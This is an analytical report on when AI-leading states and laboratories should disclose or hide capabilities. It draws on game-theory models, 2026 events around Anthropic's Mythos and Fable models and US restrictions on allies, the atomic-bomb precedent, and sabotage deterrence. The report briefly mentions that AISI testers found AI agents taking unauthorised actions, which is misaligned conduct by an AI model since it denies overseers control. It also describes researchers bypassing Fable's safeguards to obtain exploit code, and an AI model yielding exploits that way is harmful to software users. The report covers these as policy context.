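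If the rival always sped up after a warning, advanced laboratories would warn only when they lost less than 1 by doing so, and the others only when they lost less than 3. Only 44 percent of warnings would then come from advanced laboratories, so the rival would do better not to speed up. But if the rival never sped up, both kinds of laboratory would warn equally often, 70 percent of warnings would come from advanced ones, and the rival would do better to speed up. In the only stable result, the rival speeds up after 61 percent of warnings, advanced laboratories report 18 percent of the hazards they find, and the others report 28 percent.

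The result changes if a laboratory can also report privately to a smaller group of defenders without the rival finding out. A private report protects fewer people, so it is worth 3.75 instead of 4. An advanced laboratory that reports privately gives up 0.25 but avoids a loss of 3 if a public report would have made the rival speed up. It prefers the private channel whenever the chance of the rival speeding up is above 0.25/3, or about 8 percent.

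| | Public warnings only | With a private channel too |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards that advanced laboratories report | 18% | 31% |
| Hazards that other laboratories report | 28% | 33% |
| Chance that the rival speeds up after a public warning | 61% | 8% |
| Fall in the risk of an accident, in percentage points | 0.02 | 0.16 |

Advanced laboratories send about a third of their reports through the private channel, while the other laboratories report only in public. The rival still thinks a public warning has a 60 percent chance of coming from an advanced laboratory. It speeds up less often because, if it didn't, advanced laboratories would report only in private and public warnings would no longer be a sign of progress.

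In Ding's model, rewarding laboratories for public warnings can make an accident more likely. If the value of a warning rises from 4 to 7, laboratories warn more often, but the rival speeds up every time, and the risk of an accident is 0.08 percentage points higher than with no warnings. Without outside rewards, warnings always make an accident less likely, because a laboratory that wants only to avoid an accident will not warn if the rival's reaction would do more harm than good.

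The figures are calculated from invented values, and the example assumes that the private channel never leaks. The prediction about silence also assumes that the rival could still catch up. If the lead is too large for that, news of it discourages the rival, so the leading laboratory has more reason to disclose it.

### Two disclosures in 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. According to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave 11 partner organisations and more than 40 others that maintain important software access to the model, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. It also offered up to $100 million in free use of the model.

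Anthropic published details of some flaws that developers had already repaired, including a 27-year-old one in the OpenBSD operating system. For many of the others, it published only a cryptographic hash, a code that hides the details but lets Anthropic prove later that it knew them at the time. This kept the flaws from attackers while developers worked on repairs. The repairs can also protect users in rival countries, who run much of the same software, without giving those countries the model that found the flaws.

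Anthropic's announcement included test scores showing how far Mythos Preview was ahead of the company's next-best model, so rivals did not have to infer this from the warning. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Soon afterwards, OpenAI expanded its programme giving trusted users access to its models' cybersecurity abilities. Ding notes that the programme had been running since February and that public records cannot show whether Anthropic's announcement affected OpenAI's plans.

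Anthropic, an advanced laboratory, chose to warn others, which is the less common choice in Ding's example. It may have gained things the basic model leaves out, such as publicity and paying customers for its AI model after the free period. The flaws were real, so these rewards don't show that the danger was exaggerated, but they mean that the decision to warn isn't by itself evidence that the warning reduced the overall risk. In October Anthropic replaced the original arrangement with three levels of access that security professionals can apply for.

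Anthropic and OpenAI shared much less about the cryptographic weaknesses, which they reported to the US government before the public heard of them. They withheld their methods and the dates of discovery. Withholding the dates made it harder for a rival to work out when American models reached this level of ability, and so how large the American lead is.

The weakness is in mathematics that much of the internet relies on, so companies and governments around the world have to replace their cryptography. A confidential warning alone could not have protected them all. The government could prepare in private for a while but eventually had to speak publicly. The private channel in Ding's model works best when a few defenders can do most of the repairs, as with a flaw in a single program.

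The companies said they also look for such weaknesses and warn about them because American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research, and because finding a weakness early gives defenders time. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Both companies have tightened security around their most capable models and are strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They have not said how long the government knew before the public did, so outsiders cannot judge whether the warning came soon enough.

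## When does it pay to keep secrets from allies?

In June 2026 the US government barred all foreigners, including the British, from two of the strongest American AI models, but it lifted the restrictions within three weeks. In September it asked American companies to keep new models from Britain's official testers, a request it reportedly withdrew too. It did tell Britain about the cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026. Sharing with an ally may make the leading state safer by strengthening the ally, but the ally can also leak and may become a competitor.

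### What allies bring and what they can leak

Allies supply much of what a leading AI state needs. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those chips. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Allied intelligence services may notice things about a rival's laboratories that American ones miss. Other democracies are also more likely to accept American decisions about AI that they helped make.

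Britain's AISI also tests models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by examining frontier models before their release. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks AISI has more overall capacity than its American counterpart, CAISI, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. If each institute independently had a 60 percent chance of finding a given dangerous flaw, adding a second tester would cut the chance of missing it from 40 percent to 16 percent (0.4 × 0.4). The true gain would be smaller because real testers use similar methods and overlook some of the same things.

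Each partner also gives thieves another place to steal a secret from. Suppose a secret has a 2 percent chance of leaking from the leader's own laboratories in a year, and a partner adds an independent 5 percent chance. The total risk rises to about 7 percent, more than triple. If the risk from the leader's laboratories is 20 percent, the same partner raises the total only to 24 percent, though five such partners would raise it to 38 percent.

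Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, says AI companies could not stop a hostile country from stealing their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). If he is right, the United States protects little by excluding one careful British tester. The tester may not even need the weights, since it can often run the model on the developer's own computers.

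### When a partner gains more

A state may refuse to share even if it expects no leak. It may reject a deal that benefits both sides because the other side would benefit more, a worry that political scientists call relative gains. Joseph Grieco put it into a formula in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988):

*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

Here *V* is what the state gains, *W* is what its partner gains, and *k* is how much the state minds falling behind. Suppose the United States gains 2 by sharing a model with Britain, because it gets test results and a better-defended ally, while Britain gains 5. The deal is worth 2 − 3*k* to the United States, which accepts if *k* is below two thirds.

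Grieco expected *k* to be low between long-standing allies and high between enemies. An ally is unlikely to use its new strength against the leader in a war, and may use it to help. The leader still has some reason to worry, because a British company that learned how an American model works could sell a competing one.

Duncan Snidal showed in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that the worry about relative gains matters most when there are only two states and fades quickly as the number grows. A state that refuses a deal with one partner may fall behind the states that accept such deals.

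To see this in Grieco's formula, add a rival, China, that gains nothing from the American deal with Britain. Let *k* be 0.2 toward Britain and 1 toward China. The United States falls behind Britain by 3 but moves ahead of China by 2, so the deal is worth

2 − 0.2 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 3.4

If the secret leaks and China gains 5 from it, the value of sharing falls to −1.6. On these numbers, sharing is worthwhile as long as the chance of a leak is below 68 percent. For a secret that would bring China 20, the limit is 17 percent. A leader can therefore share test results and warnings with several allies while keeping its weights and best training methods to itself or a few partners.

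Snidal's result is less reassuring for the United States and China, which are so far ahead of other states in AI that each has good reason to watch what the other gains.

### The atomic precedent

The United States has tried both sharing atomic bomb research with Britain and withholding it. British scientists were ahead at first. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need only a small amount of uranium-235, and a British report in 1941 helped persuade American officials that a bomb was feasible. By early 1943 the American project was much larger than the British one, and its leaders had cut back what they told the British.

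Roosevelt and Churchill restored the partnership in August 1943 with the Quebec Agreement. Each country promised never to use the bomb against the other, and to get the other's consent before using it on anyone else or passing on information. Britain also let the American president decide what commercial benefit it would get from atomic energy after the war, which eased an American worry about relative gains. About twenty British scientists then joined the laboratory at Los Alamos. General Groves later called British help useful but not vital, though he thought there would probably have been no bomb to drop on Hiroshima without British interest.

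One of the scientists was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born communist who had been passing British atomic secrets to the Soviet Union since 1941. American officials had accepted British assurances about the mission's members instead of investigating them. If they had excluded the British, they would have kept the most valuable Soviet spy out of Los Alamos. The Soviets would still have learned about the implosion design, because Theodore Hall, an American physicist there, independently told them about it. But without Fuchs, Soviet scientists would have had a less detailed account and less reason to trust it. Holloway's estimate that spying saved the Soviets two to three years covers all the spies, so Fuchs alone probably saved them less.

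In August 1946 the McMahon Act banned the sharing of atomic secrets with any foreign country. Most members of Congress didn't know about the Quebec Agreement, but they knew that Canada had uncovered a Soviet spy ring that included a British physicist, Alan Nunn May. Klaus Fuchs's spying didn't influence the decision, since he did not confess until January 1950.

The ban came too late to protect the wartime designs, but it did protect some later secrets. Fuchs kept spying from Britain's atomic laboratory until 1949, and Donald Maclean, another Soviet spy, served as British secretary of the committee that oversaw the remaining cooperation. With full sharing, both men would have had more to pass on, perhaps including early American work on the hydrogen bomb.

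Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own atomic bomb. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led the design, and Britain tested the bomb on October 3, 1952, three years after the Soviet Union's first test. Britain was poor after the war and spent less, but American secrecy still seems to have delayed an ally longer than an enemy. The United States and Britain also each paid for much of the same research.

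Washington still needed British cooperation, because the two governments jointly controlled the supply of uranium ore from the Belgian Congo. In January 1948 the United States offered a limited exchange of information and got more of the ore, and Britain gave up its right to be consulted before the Americans used the bomb. Talks on a closer partnership began in 1949 and collapsed after Fuchs's arrest.

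The United States resumed sharing nuclear weapons information with Britain in July 1958, after Sputnik and after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb. Congress allowed the fullest exchange only with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own weapons, so Britain regained American help by first making that progress without it. A country that loses access to American AI today has a quicker alternative, which is to download an open-weight model that is only months behind.

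### The June restrictions

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive work. On the evening of June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using either one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered even the company's foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed Commerce had sent the order. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality on the spot, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

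The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They had made the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, sets out the government's two legal grounds. One is the power to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might obtain the models.

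Neither ground is about a threat from Britain or France. The order applied to allies because it applied to every foreigner, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. The firm also notes that the Commerce Department had long held that using software over the internet, without receiving its code, is not an export. A White House spokesman said the government was weighing innovation against security concerns that affect "both the United States and our allies", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

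Anthropic replied that the danger was minor. It tested eight other models, including the freely available Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could write the same exploit. The company had an obvious interest in this result. But if the result is correct, any dangerous capability in the Amazon report that the order denied to allies was one a rival already had. The government had a stronger case for restricting Mythos, which Anthropic itself describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws.

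Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the order "baffling" in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The administration was willing to loosen controls on selling advanced chips to China, yet it had cut off close allies, many of whom were already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in their own systems.

Britain spent the following weekend asking for an exemption. A source close to President Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The evidence for the lobbying is stronger than the evidence for the wording of the refusal, which comes from that one unnamed source. At the G7 summit in Évian, allied representatives raised with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick a scheme to give "trusted partners" access, according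 to people familiar with the talks cited in The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reported that President Macron then led talks on the idea with other leaders and technology executives. They reached no public agreement.

The United States applied the idea at home first. Albergotti and Smith (2026) report in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 on June 26. Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could use it too. A French engineer at an approved American company therefore regained access before the French government did, which suggests that Washington cared more about which organisation held the model than about users' nationality.

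Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable to users worldwide the next day. Lutnick said publicly that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Bove 2026). Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases and promised the government earlier access to future models.

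Access to Mythos was restored more slowly. On June 30 Anthropic was still coordinating with the government to extend access to foreign partners. The company planned to add 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, and Commerce kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not begin testing Mythos 5 until September.

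### The request about British testers

AISI helped test Fable's safeguards before the June launch. But Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without first giving the model to AISI. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that month before its release, so not all American companies were withholding their models at that point.

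On September 24 Politico reported that the White House cyber office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An unnamed senior American official said the request was made because the developers are American companies and the government wanted to secure US systems before partners saw the models. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Reuters, 2026) reported the same security aim. The American official also said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That could be true if American testers had always gone first, but the British tests of Fable and Astra show that the policy had not previously stopped AISI from testing models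 before release.

The security reason makes some sense for a short period. If a new model finds flaws in software that American agencies use, the agencies may want to fix those flaws before anyone else can run the model. But a British tester would be dangerous only if it leaked the model or used it against the United States, and the official alleged neither. British and American agencies also use much of the same software, so a British tester might find a flaw that the Americans had missed.

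Some analysts, including Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, saw a political motive. McBride argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. It might therefore see a British-led network of safety institutes, all relying on early access to American models, as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. His reading fits the complaint about American companies, but no official has given it as the reason.

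The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the White House had dropped the request after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about the report, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). By mid-November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri had written that AISI regained access after 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. Measured from the launch of Mythos 5.1, the interruption lasted at least 40 days for Anthropic's strongest model.

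| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 | US bars all foreign nationals | Anthropic's statement, a US official's confirmation and the terms of the letter |
| June 13–15 | US refuses a British exemption | One unnamed source |
| June 26 | Selected US organisations regain Mythos 5 | A second Commerce letter and Anthropic's statement |
| June 30 | US lifts the controls | Public statements by Lutnick and Anthropic |
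| September 1 | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 without AISI testing | Press reports, and AISI's director acknowledged the lack of access |
| September 24 | White House request becomes known | Unnamed American and British officials |
| October 11 | White House reversal becomes known | A newspaper report, which later writers accept |

### How allies responded

The US government kept its allies despite these decisions. In late June, while the controls were in force, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supply chains for AI. But allies began planning for the next interruption. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that governments were deciding to work with American suppliers where they could and "build around what we can't".

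An ally that relies on American models can insure itself against losing access to them. Suppose a temporary cut-off would cost it 10 units, and a domestic AI programme costs 1 unit a year more than it earns. The programme is worthwhile if the ally expects a cut-off in more than 10 percent of years. Keeping an open-weight model ready as a substitute might cost only 0.3 units a year, which would be worthwhile above 3 percent. On these invented numbers, a small loss of confidence would lead allies to open-weight models, and a larger one would lead them to build their own programmes. Repeated cut-offs would lower an ally's confidence even if each were brief.

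Britain had already set up a £500 million fund for domestic AI developers before June, and private investors were raising a further £1 billion for infrastructure. The ban gave supporters of these projects a new argument, but the projects would not soon replace an American frontier model. *Anthropic's Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of 'sovereign AI' Strategies* (Chandler, 2026) argues that the episode showed both the need for independence from American models and how hard it is to achieve. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis because so much infrastructure may depend on one supplier.

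The evidence for a move to Chinese models is weaker. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that some countries already prefer China's open models, but it does not show that the June order changed anyone's mind. Switching is clearly possible because Chinese developers publish strong open-weight models, partly to win users in such countries. If allied companies switched, the United States would lose customers and some of its ability to see how people abroad use or misuse advanced AI.

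Chatham House argues that restrictions on allied governments and safety institutes also leave the United States less prepared for a cross-border crisis, because partners then share less evidence. That effect is hard to measure, but AISI's record makes it plausible. In August, its testers found that OpenAI and Anthropic agents had taken unauthorised actions in the laboratory. American regulators would want to know this as much as British ones.

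### Testing agreements, coalitions and joint projects

The simplest arrangement is for two governments to agree to test models together. Britain and the United States signed such an agreement in April 2024, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI, Anthropic To Share AI Models With US Government*. The IET reported that their institutes planned a common approach to testing and at least one joint exercise on a publicly accessible model. The institutes soon moved on to unreleased models from three leading companies. This kind of agreement suits a leading state that wants a second opinion without handing over weights or methods.

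Britain has no frontier model to offer in return, but it can offer test results and skilled testers. Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, thought that the British government might already be ahead of the American one in the most sensitive security evaluations. But AISI has no legal power to demand a model. Developers share their models voluntarily, so a White House request was enough to interrupt testing. Britain could make testing compulsory for models sold there, and according to Sandle, Narayan has said the government would consider regulation if it seemed likely to help. A legal duty would, however, put American companies in a difficult position if Washington asked them to refuse.

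Zelikow and colleagues propose a broader coalition to defend against hostile uses of AI. (Anthropic has since hired one of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, as its chief global affairs officer.) Governments would create or choose institutions that could work inside the leading companies while protecting their trade secrets. These institutions would study what the most dangerous people and states could do with the best models, including models that no private company has built, and develop countermeasures. They would also need enough ongoing access to know when to take emergency measures to secure a model.

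Under the plan, a small group of countries would handle defence, a larger one would include countries that supply AI hardware or have their own safety institutes, and further arrangements would serve the rest of the world. The plan calls for members that are "ready, willing, and able", because a country that cannot protect secrets would endanger the others. The leak calculation above supports keeping the most sensitive work in the smallest group, since a leak is much more likely with five partners that each carry a 5 percent yearly risk than with one.

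A coalition makes sense when several countries control things the leader needs. Britain could bargain with uranium ore in 1948, and the Netherlands could bargain with chip-making machines today. This mutual dependence also makes a promise of access more believable, since a leader that cuts off its suppliers may lose supplies in return. The G7's "trusted partners" idea was less ambitious, because it would have given allies access without settling what they owed or when Washington could withdraw the access. An official from the United Arab Emirates told Axios that partners wanted to help set common standards rather than have controls imposed on them.

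Joint development requires allies to match their security rules more closely than other forms of cooperation do. Britain cleared Klaus Fuchs to work on the Manhattan Project, and he passed its secrets to the Soviet Union, which shows why one country's vetting should satisfy the others before its scientists arrive. The allies also need to agree on who may use the result, as Britain and the United States tried to do in the Quebec Agreement.

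| Arrangement | What the leader shares | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral testing | Access to models for a limited time | The partner tests well, and the leader can keep the weights at home |
| Coalition for defence | Threat assessments, countermeasures and some access | Members face the same threats, supply one another and protect secrets to a common standard |
| Joint development | Methods and some control over weights | No member can succeed alone in time, and each can trust the others' vetting |

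All of them depend on whether the leader will keep its word. The Quebec Agreement was an executive promise that most of Congress had never seen, and a new law overrode it within three years. The 1958 agreement rested on a public change in the law and is still in force. Congress could give allied testers similar protection by requiring notice before a cut-off and allowing one only when the government can identify a specific danger. The president would lose some freedom to act quickly, though an exception for leaks already in progress would preserve most of that freedom.

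Joint development is the hardest form of cooperation to justify to a state that is already ahead. In 1943 the United States wanted to build an atomic bomb before Germany did, and British scientists could help. In 2026 the strongest models, the companies that build them and most of the money are American, so allies have more reason to propose a joint project than Washington has to accept one. That could change if shortages of chips or electricity kept American companies from training their next models at home, or if China caught up.

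## How do hostility and the fear of attack change the choice?

An ally that loses access to American AI can look for another supplier, but a hostile rival that fears falling behind for good may respond more dangerously, such as by deploying its own AI before it is safe or trying to wreck the leading state's. How much the leading state should hide therefore depends partly on how frightened its rival already is.

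### When one state's defences threaten another

Jervis's 1978 article explains why two states that only want to be safe may still arm against each other. It asks how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. Suppose states A and B each have forces worth $100, and neither can tell the other's defensive forces from offensive ones. If 50 cents of defence offsets a dollar of attack, each state has twice what it needs. If offsetting a dollar takes two dollars, A needs $200 to feel safe from B, B then needs $400 to feel safe from A, and they can't both feel safe, however much they spend.

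If two states can tell offensive forces from defensive ones, each can protect itself without alarming the other. Jervis combined this condition with whether offense or defense has the advantage, which gave him four cases.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Postures look alike | Most dangerous, since even peaceful states arm and may strike early | States still alarm each other, but both can be fairly safe |
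| Postures look different | Peaceful states can recognise each other, but an aggressor is a serious threat | Safest |

Leaders' beliefs also matter. In 1914 many European leaders thought, wrongly as trench warfare later showed, that attack had the advantage, so they planned to strike quickly.

In AI hacking, whether attackers or defenders have the advantage depends on who gets a capability first. Project Glasswing let defenders fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model, while GLM-5.3 could turn a published fix into an attack before users had installed it. The same model can find flaws for either side, so offensive and defensive postures look alike.

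A race to superintelligence could be the most dangerous of the four cases. If one state's lead kept growing by itself, the other state could not offset it by spending more on defence. A superintelligence project might also look like an ordinary commercial data centre from outside. But if Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would still protect a state from a rival with very advanced AI, defence keeps its advantage and the danger is much smaller.

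### How a hostile laggard behaves

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model two states competing to be first to use a powerful technology successfully. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and a fixed chance of moving up a level each period. It can wait or deploy any version its knowledge allows. The most powerful version it can build is the most likely both to win and to cause a disaster. A version one level below its limit is safer. At the highest level of knowledge, the technology always works and is never dangerous.

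Each state's payoff is 0 if it wins, −*e* if it loses, and −1 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the enmity between the two states and lies between 0 and 1. A disaster is therefore always worse than losing, though only slightly worse for bitter enemies.

In one of the paper's examples, an attempt at the limit of a state's knowledge has an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster, and one made a level below the limit has a 1 percent chance. Suppose an attempt with the basic version has a 14 percent chance of ending the race, through victory or disaster. If a laggard at the lowest level deploys it, the laggard has a 3 percent chance of winning and an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster. A leader at the middle level can deploy an equally capable version with a 13 percent chance of winning and a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster.

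A laggard might still take this bad gamble because the leader may otherwise win. The laggard loses 0.13*e* + 0.01 on average from each attempt by the leader, and 0.11 from each attempt of its own. If *e* is 0.5, it loses 0.075 from the leader's attempt, so it prefers to wait. If *e* is 0.9, it loses 0.127, so it gambles.

The table shows the chance that the whole race ends in disaster, assuming a 1 percent chance of moving up a level per period. In the last column, both states are at the middle level.

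| Enmity | Laggard one level behind | States level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 7% |
| 0.9 | 41% | 7% |

At low enmity, both states wait until the technology is completely safe. At high enmity, closing the gap cuts the risk from 41 to 7 percent, because a laggard that catches up can compete with a safer version. *Safety Not Guaranteed* shows that, in general, closing the gap raises the shared risk when the laggard is moderately hostile or very weak, because such a laggard holds back until it catches up. In this example, the rise at an enmity of 0.5 is too small to show.

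Emery-Xu and colleagues found that a large known gap made a race safer because the leader was far enough ahead to be careful. In this model the leader is careful too, but a desperate laggard may still gamble on a weaker version. The two models give the same result when the laggard is so weak that cutting corners on safety would not help it win.

Secrecy about methods may therefore keep a hostile rival in the most dangerous position, capable enough to gamble but too far behind to wait. Sharing the methods would not necessarily solve this. Stafford and colleagues consider a world in which spying makes secrets impossible. Two bitter enemies with the same knowledge would take fewer risks than if one trailed, but openness could also turn a harmless laggard into a capable one. A leader that expected its advantage to leak would also have a reason to use it quickly. The researchers think it may be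 better to reduce enmity, or to dissuade both sides from deploying the technology, than to change the gap between them.

The model can't show what happens when a state hides its progress, because each state always knows the other's level. It also excludes governments that would rather risk a disaster for everyone than lose. Such a government would be more reckless than any state in the table.

### When safer technology invites more risk

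Making a technology safer can encourage rivals to use it sooner, an effect called risk compensation. Stafford and colleagues give an example with an enmity of 0.3, in which one state starts a level behind. A cautious attempt has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, and each state has a 25 percent chance of learning more in each period. Their values give these results:

| Chance of disaster when a state deploys its most powerful version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
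|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait while one is behind, and use a safer version once level | 4% |
| 19% | The leader uses a safer version, and both use the most powerful once level | 10% |
| 15% | Both always use the most powerful | 16% |
| 6% | Both always use the most powerful | 6% |

An improvement from 22 to 15 percent quadruples the overall risk. Even at 6 percent, the race is more dangerous than it was before anyone improved the technology.

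Sharing safety techniques with a rival is most likely to backfire when enmity is low, because a cautious state may respond by using more powerful versions of the technology that it had avoided. Bitter enemies may already be using their most powerful versions, so making those safer reduces the danger. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety work until it makes a large difference, or focus on making a less powerful version safe enough to replace the dangerous one.

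Major powers, for example, have held back from using fully autonomous weapons, partly because they fear horrific mistakes. A government might drop that caution once the weapons became somewhat more reliable, even though a serious risk remained.

### Why a state might strike first

A state that expects to become much weaker than its rival may prefer to fight while it still has a chance. Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* explains that bargaining may fail to prevent this because the rising rival can't bind itself to treat the declining state well once it is strong enough to break its promise.

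Suppose two states divide something worth 1. If B attacks now, it has a 60 percent chance of taking everything, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting, so B expects 0.5 and A expects 0.3. In a few years, B's chance of winning will fall to 20 percent, and it will have to accept any offer above 0.1. A permanent split of 0.55 for B and 0.45 for A would be better for both than war today. But A would have no reason to honour it later, so B attacks unless A can give it enough in the meantime.

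Superintelligence might shift the balance of power unusually far and fast. The leading state could promise to share the benefits or to leave its rival's government alone, but the promise would be least reliable once the system worked. Verified limits on development address this problem more directly than promises because they prevent such a large shift in power.

### Does hiding a project prevent an attack?

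A rival can't attack a project it doesn't know about. But if it suspects one, it may attack without knowing how advanced the project is or whether it exists. Whether secrecy makes an attack more or less likely depends on what the rival suspects before it learns anything.

Let *q* be the probability the rival assigns to the leader being close to a permanent advantage. Suppose that the rival would lose 10 units if it were overtaken and 3 if it attacked, and that an attack always works. The rival attacks if 10*q* is greater than 3, that is, if *q* is above 30 percent.

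If the rival starts with *q* at 20 percent and learns nothing more, it does not attack. If the leader had opened its laboratories, the rival would have attacked in the 20 percent of cases where its fear was justified, so secrecy prevents those attacks. If *q* starts at 40 percent, a rival that learns nothing more always attacks. Openness would have prevented the attack in the 60 percent of cases where the rival had nothing to fear.

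Hostility makes the second case more likely because it increases suspicion and makes defeat look worse. If the rival would lose 20 instead of 10 by being overtaken, it attacks whenever *q* is above 15 percent. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, doubt protects a weak state because its enemy fears that it is already armed. Here the rival fears what the leader will become, so doubt can make an attack more likely.

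Hiding a project's location affects a rival's decision to attack differently from hiding its purpose. If the rival can find only half of the important sites, and an attack therefore works half the time, attacking is worthwhile only if *q* is above 60 percent. A state might reasonably keep its backup data centres secret while showing its rival that it is not about to deploy a superintelligence. But if the rival discovered the hidden sites, it would probably take them as evidence of a plan to break away.

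States can badly overestimate what they can't see, as the United States did with Soviet missiles during the supposed missile gap and with Iraq's weapons programs before the 2003 invasion. Only the mistake about Iraq contributed to a war, and Iraq could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. The United States and China both can, which is one reason to expect them to be more cautious with each other.

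### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of attack could keep the peace. They say a state seeking sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might secretly interfere with training, launch a cyberattack on a data centre's power supply or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. If every state's projects are vulnerable, no state gains by trying. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

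Besides making a threat, the United States would strengthen its own AI industry and keep dangerous AI from criminals and terrorists, according to the summary of the plan in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025). Deterrence would not require a state to publish its methods, but its rivals would have to be able to see that it was not making a bid for dominance. Complete secrecy would undermine the arrangement, since a state can't benefit from staying below a limit if nobody can tell that it has.

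In 2025, the RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned the comparison between Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, which everyone would notice. MAIM requires a state to act before its rival does anything so obvious, based on a judgment about the rival's research. Jason Ross Arnold makes a related objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. Satellites can photograph a data centre but not a better algorithm, so a state might miss the decisive advance or attack a harmless project.

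Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that a serious project needs so many chips and people that foreign intelligence services could learn about it, and that deterrence can work without a perfectly precise limit. Their argument is more convincing about detecting a project than about tracking its progress. A rival that can count the chips may still not know whether it has a year or a week to act, and a false alarm could start the war that deterrence was supposed to prevent.

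Successful sabotage may also only delay the project and persuade its owner to hide the next one. Some scholars therefore want states to threaten retaliation for sabotage instead. Hatz cites a 2022 paper by Baum and colleagues, who suggest that credible threats of this kind, made to protect essential AI infrastructure, could let rival AI powers coexist fairly peacefully. A state that threatened both sabotage and retaliation would have to persuade its rival that only one side could legitimately attack data centres, or agree with it on when both could.

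### American and Chinese talks

In late 2026 the United States and China were talking about AI risks while competing as hard as before. On the day President Trump met President Xi in Washington in September, Trump wrote of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is," and said China felt the same way, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Yet the summit produced a regular dialogue on AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. It was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In mid-November there was still no public information about who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China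 AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

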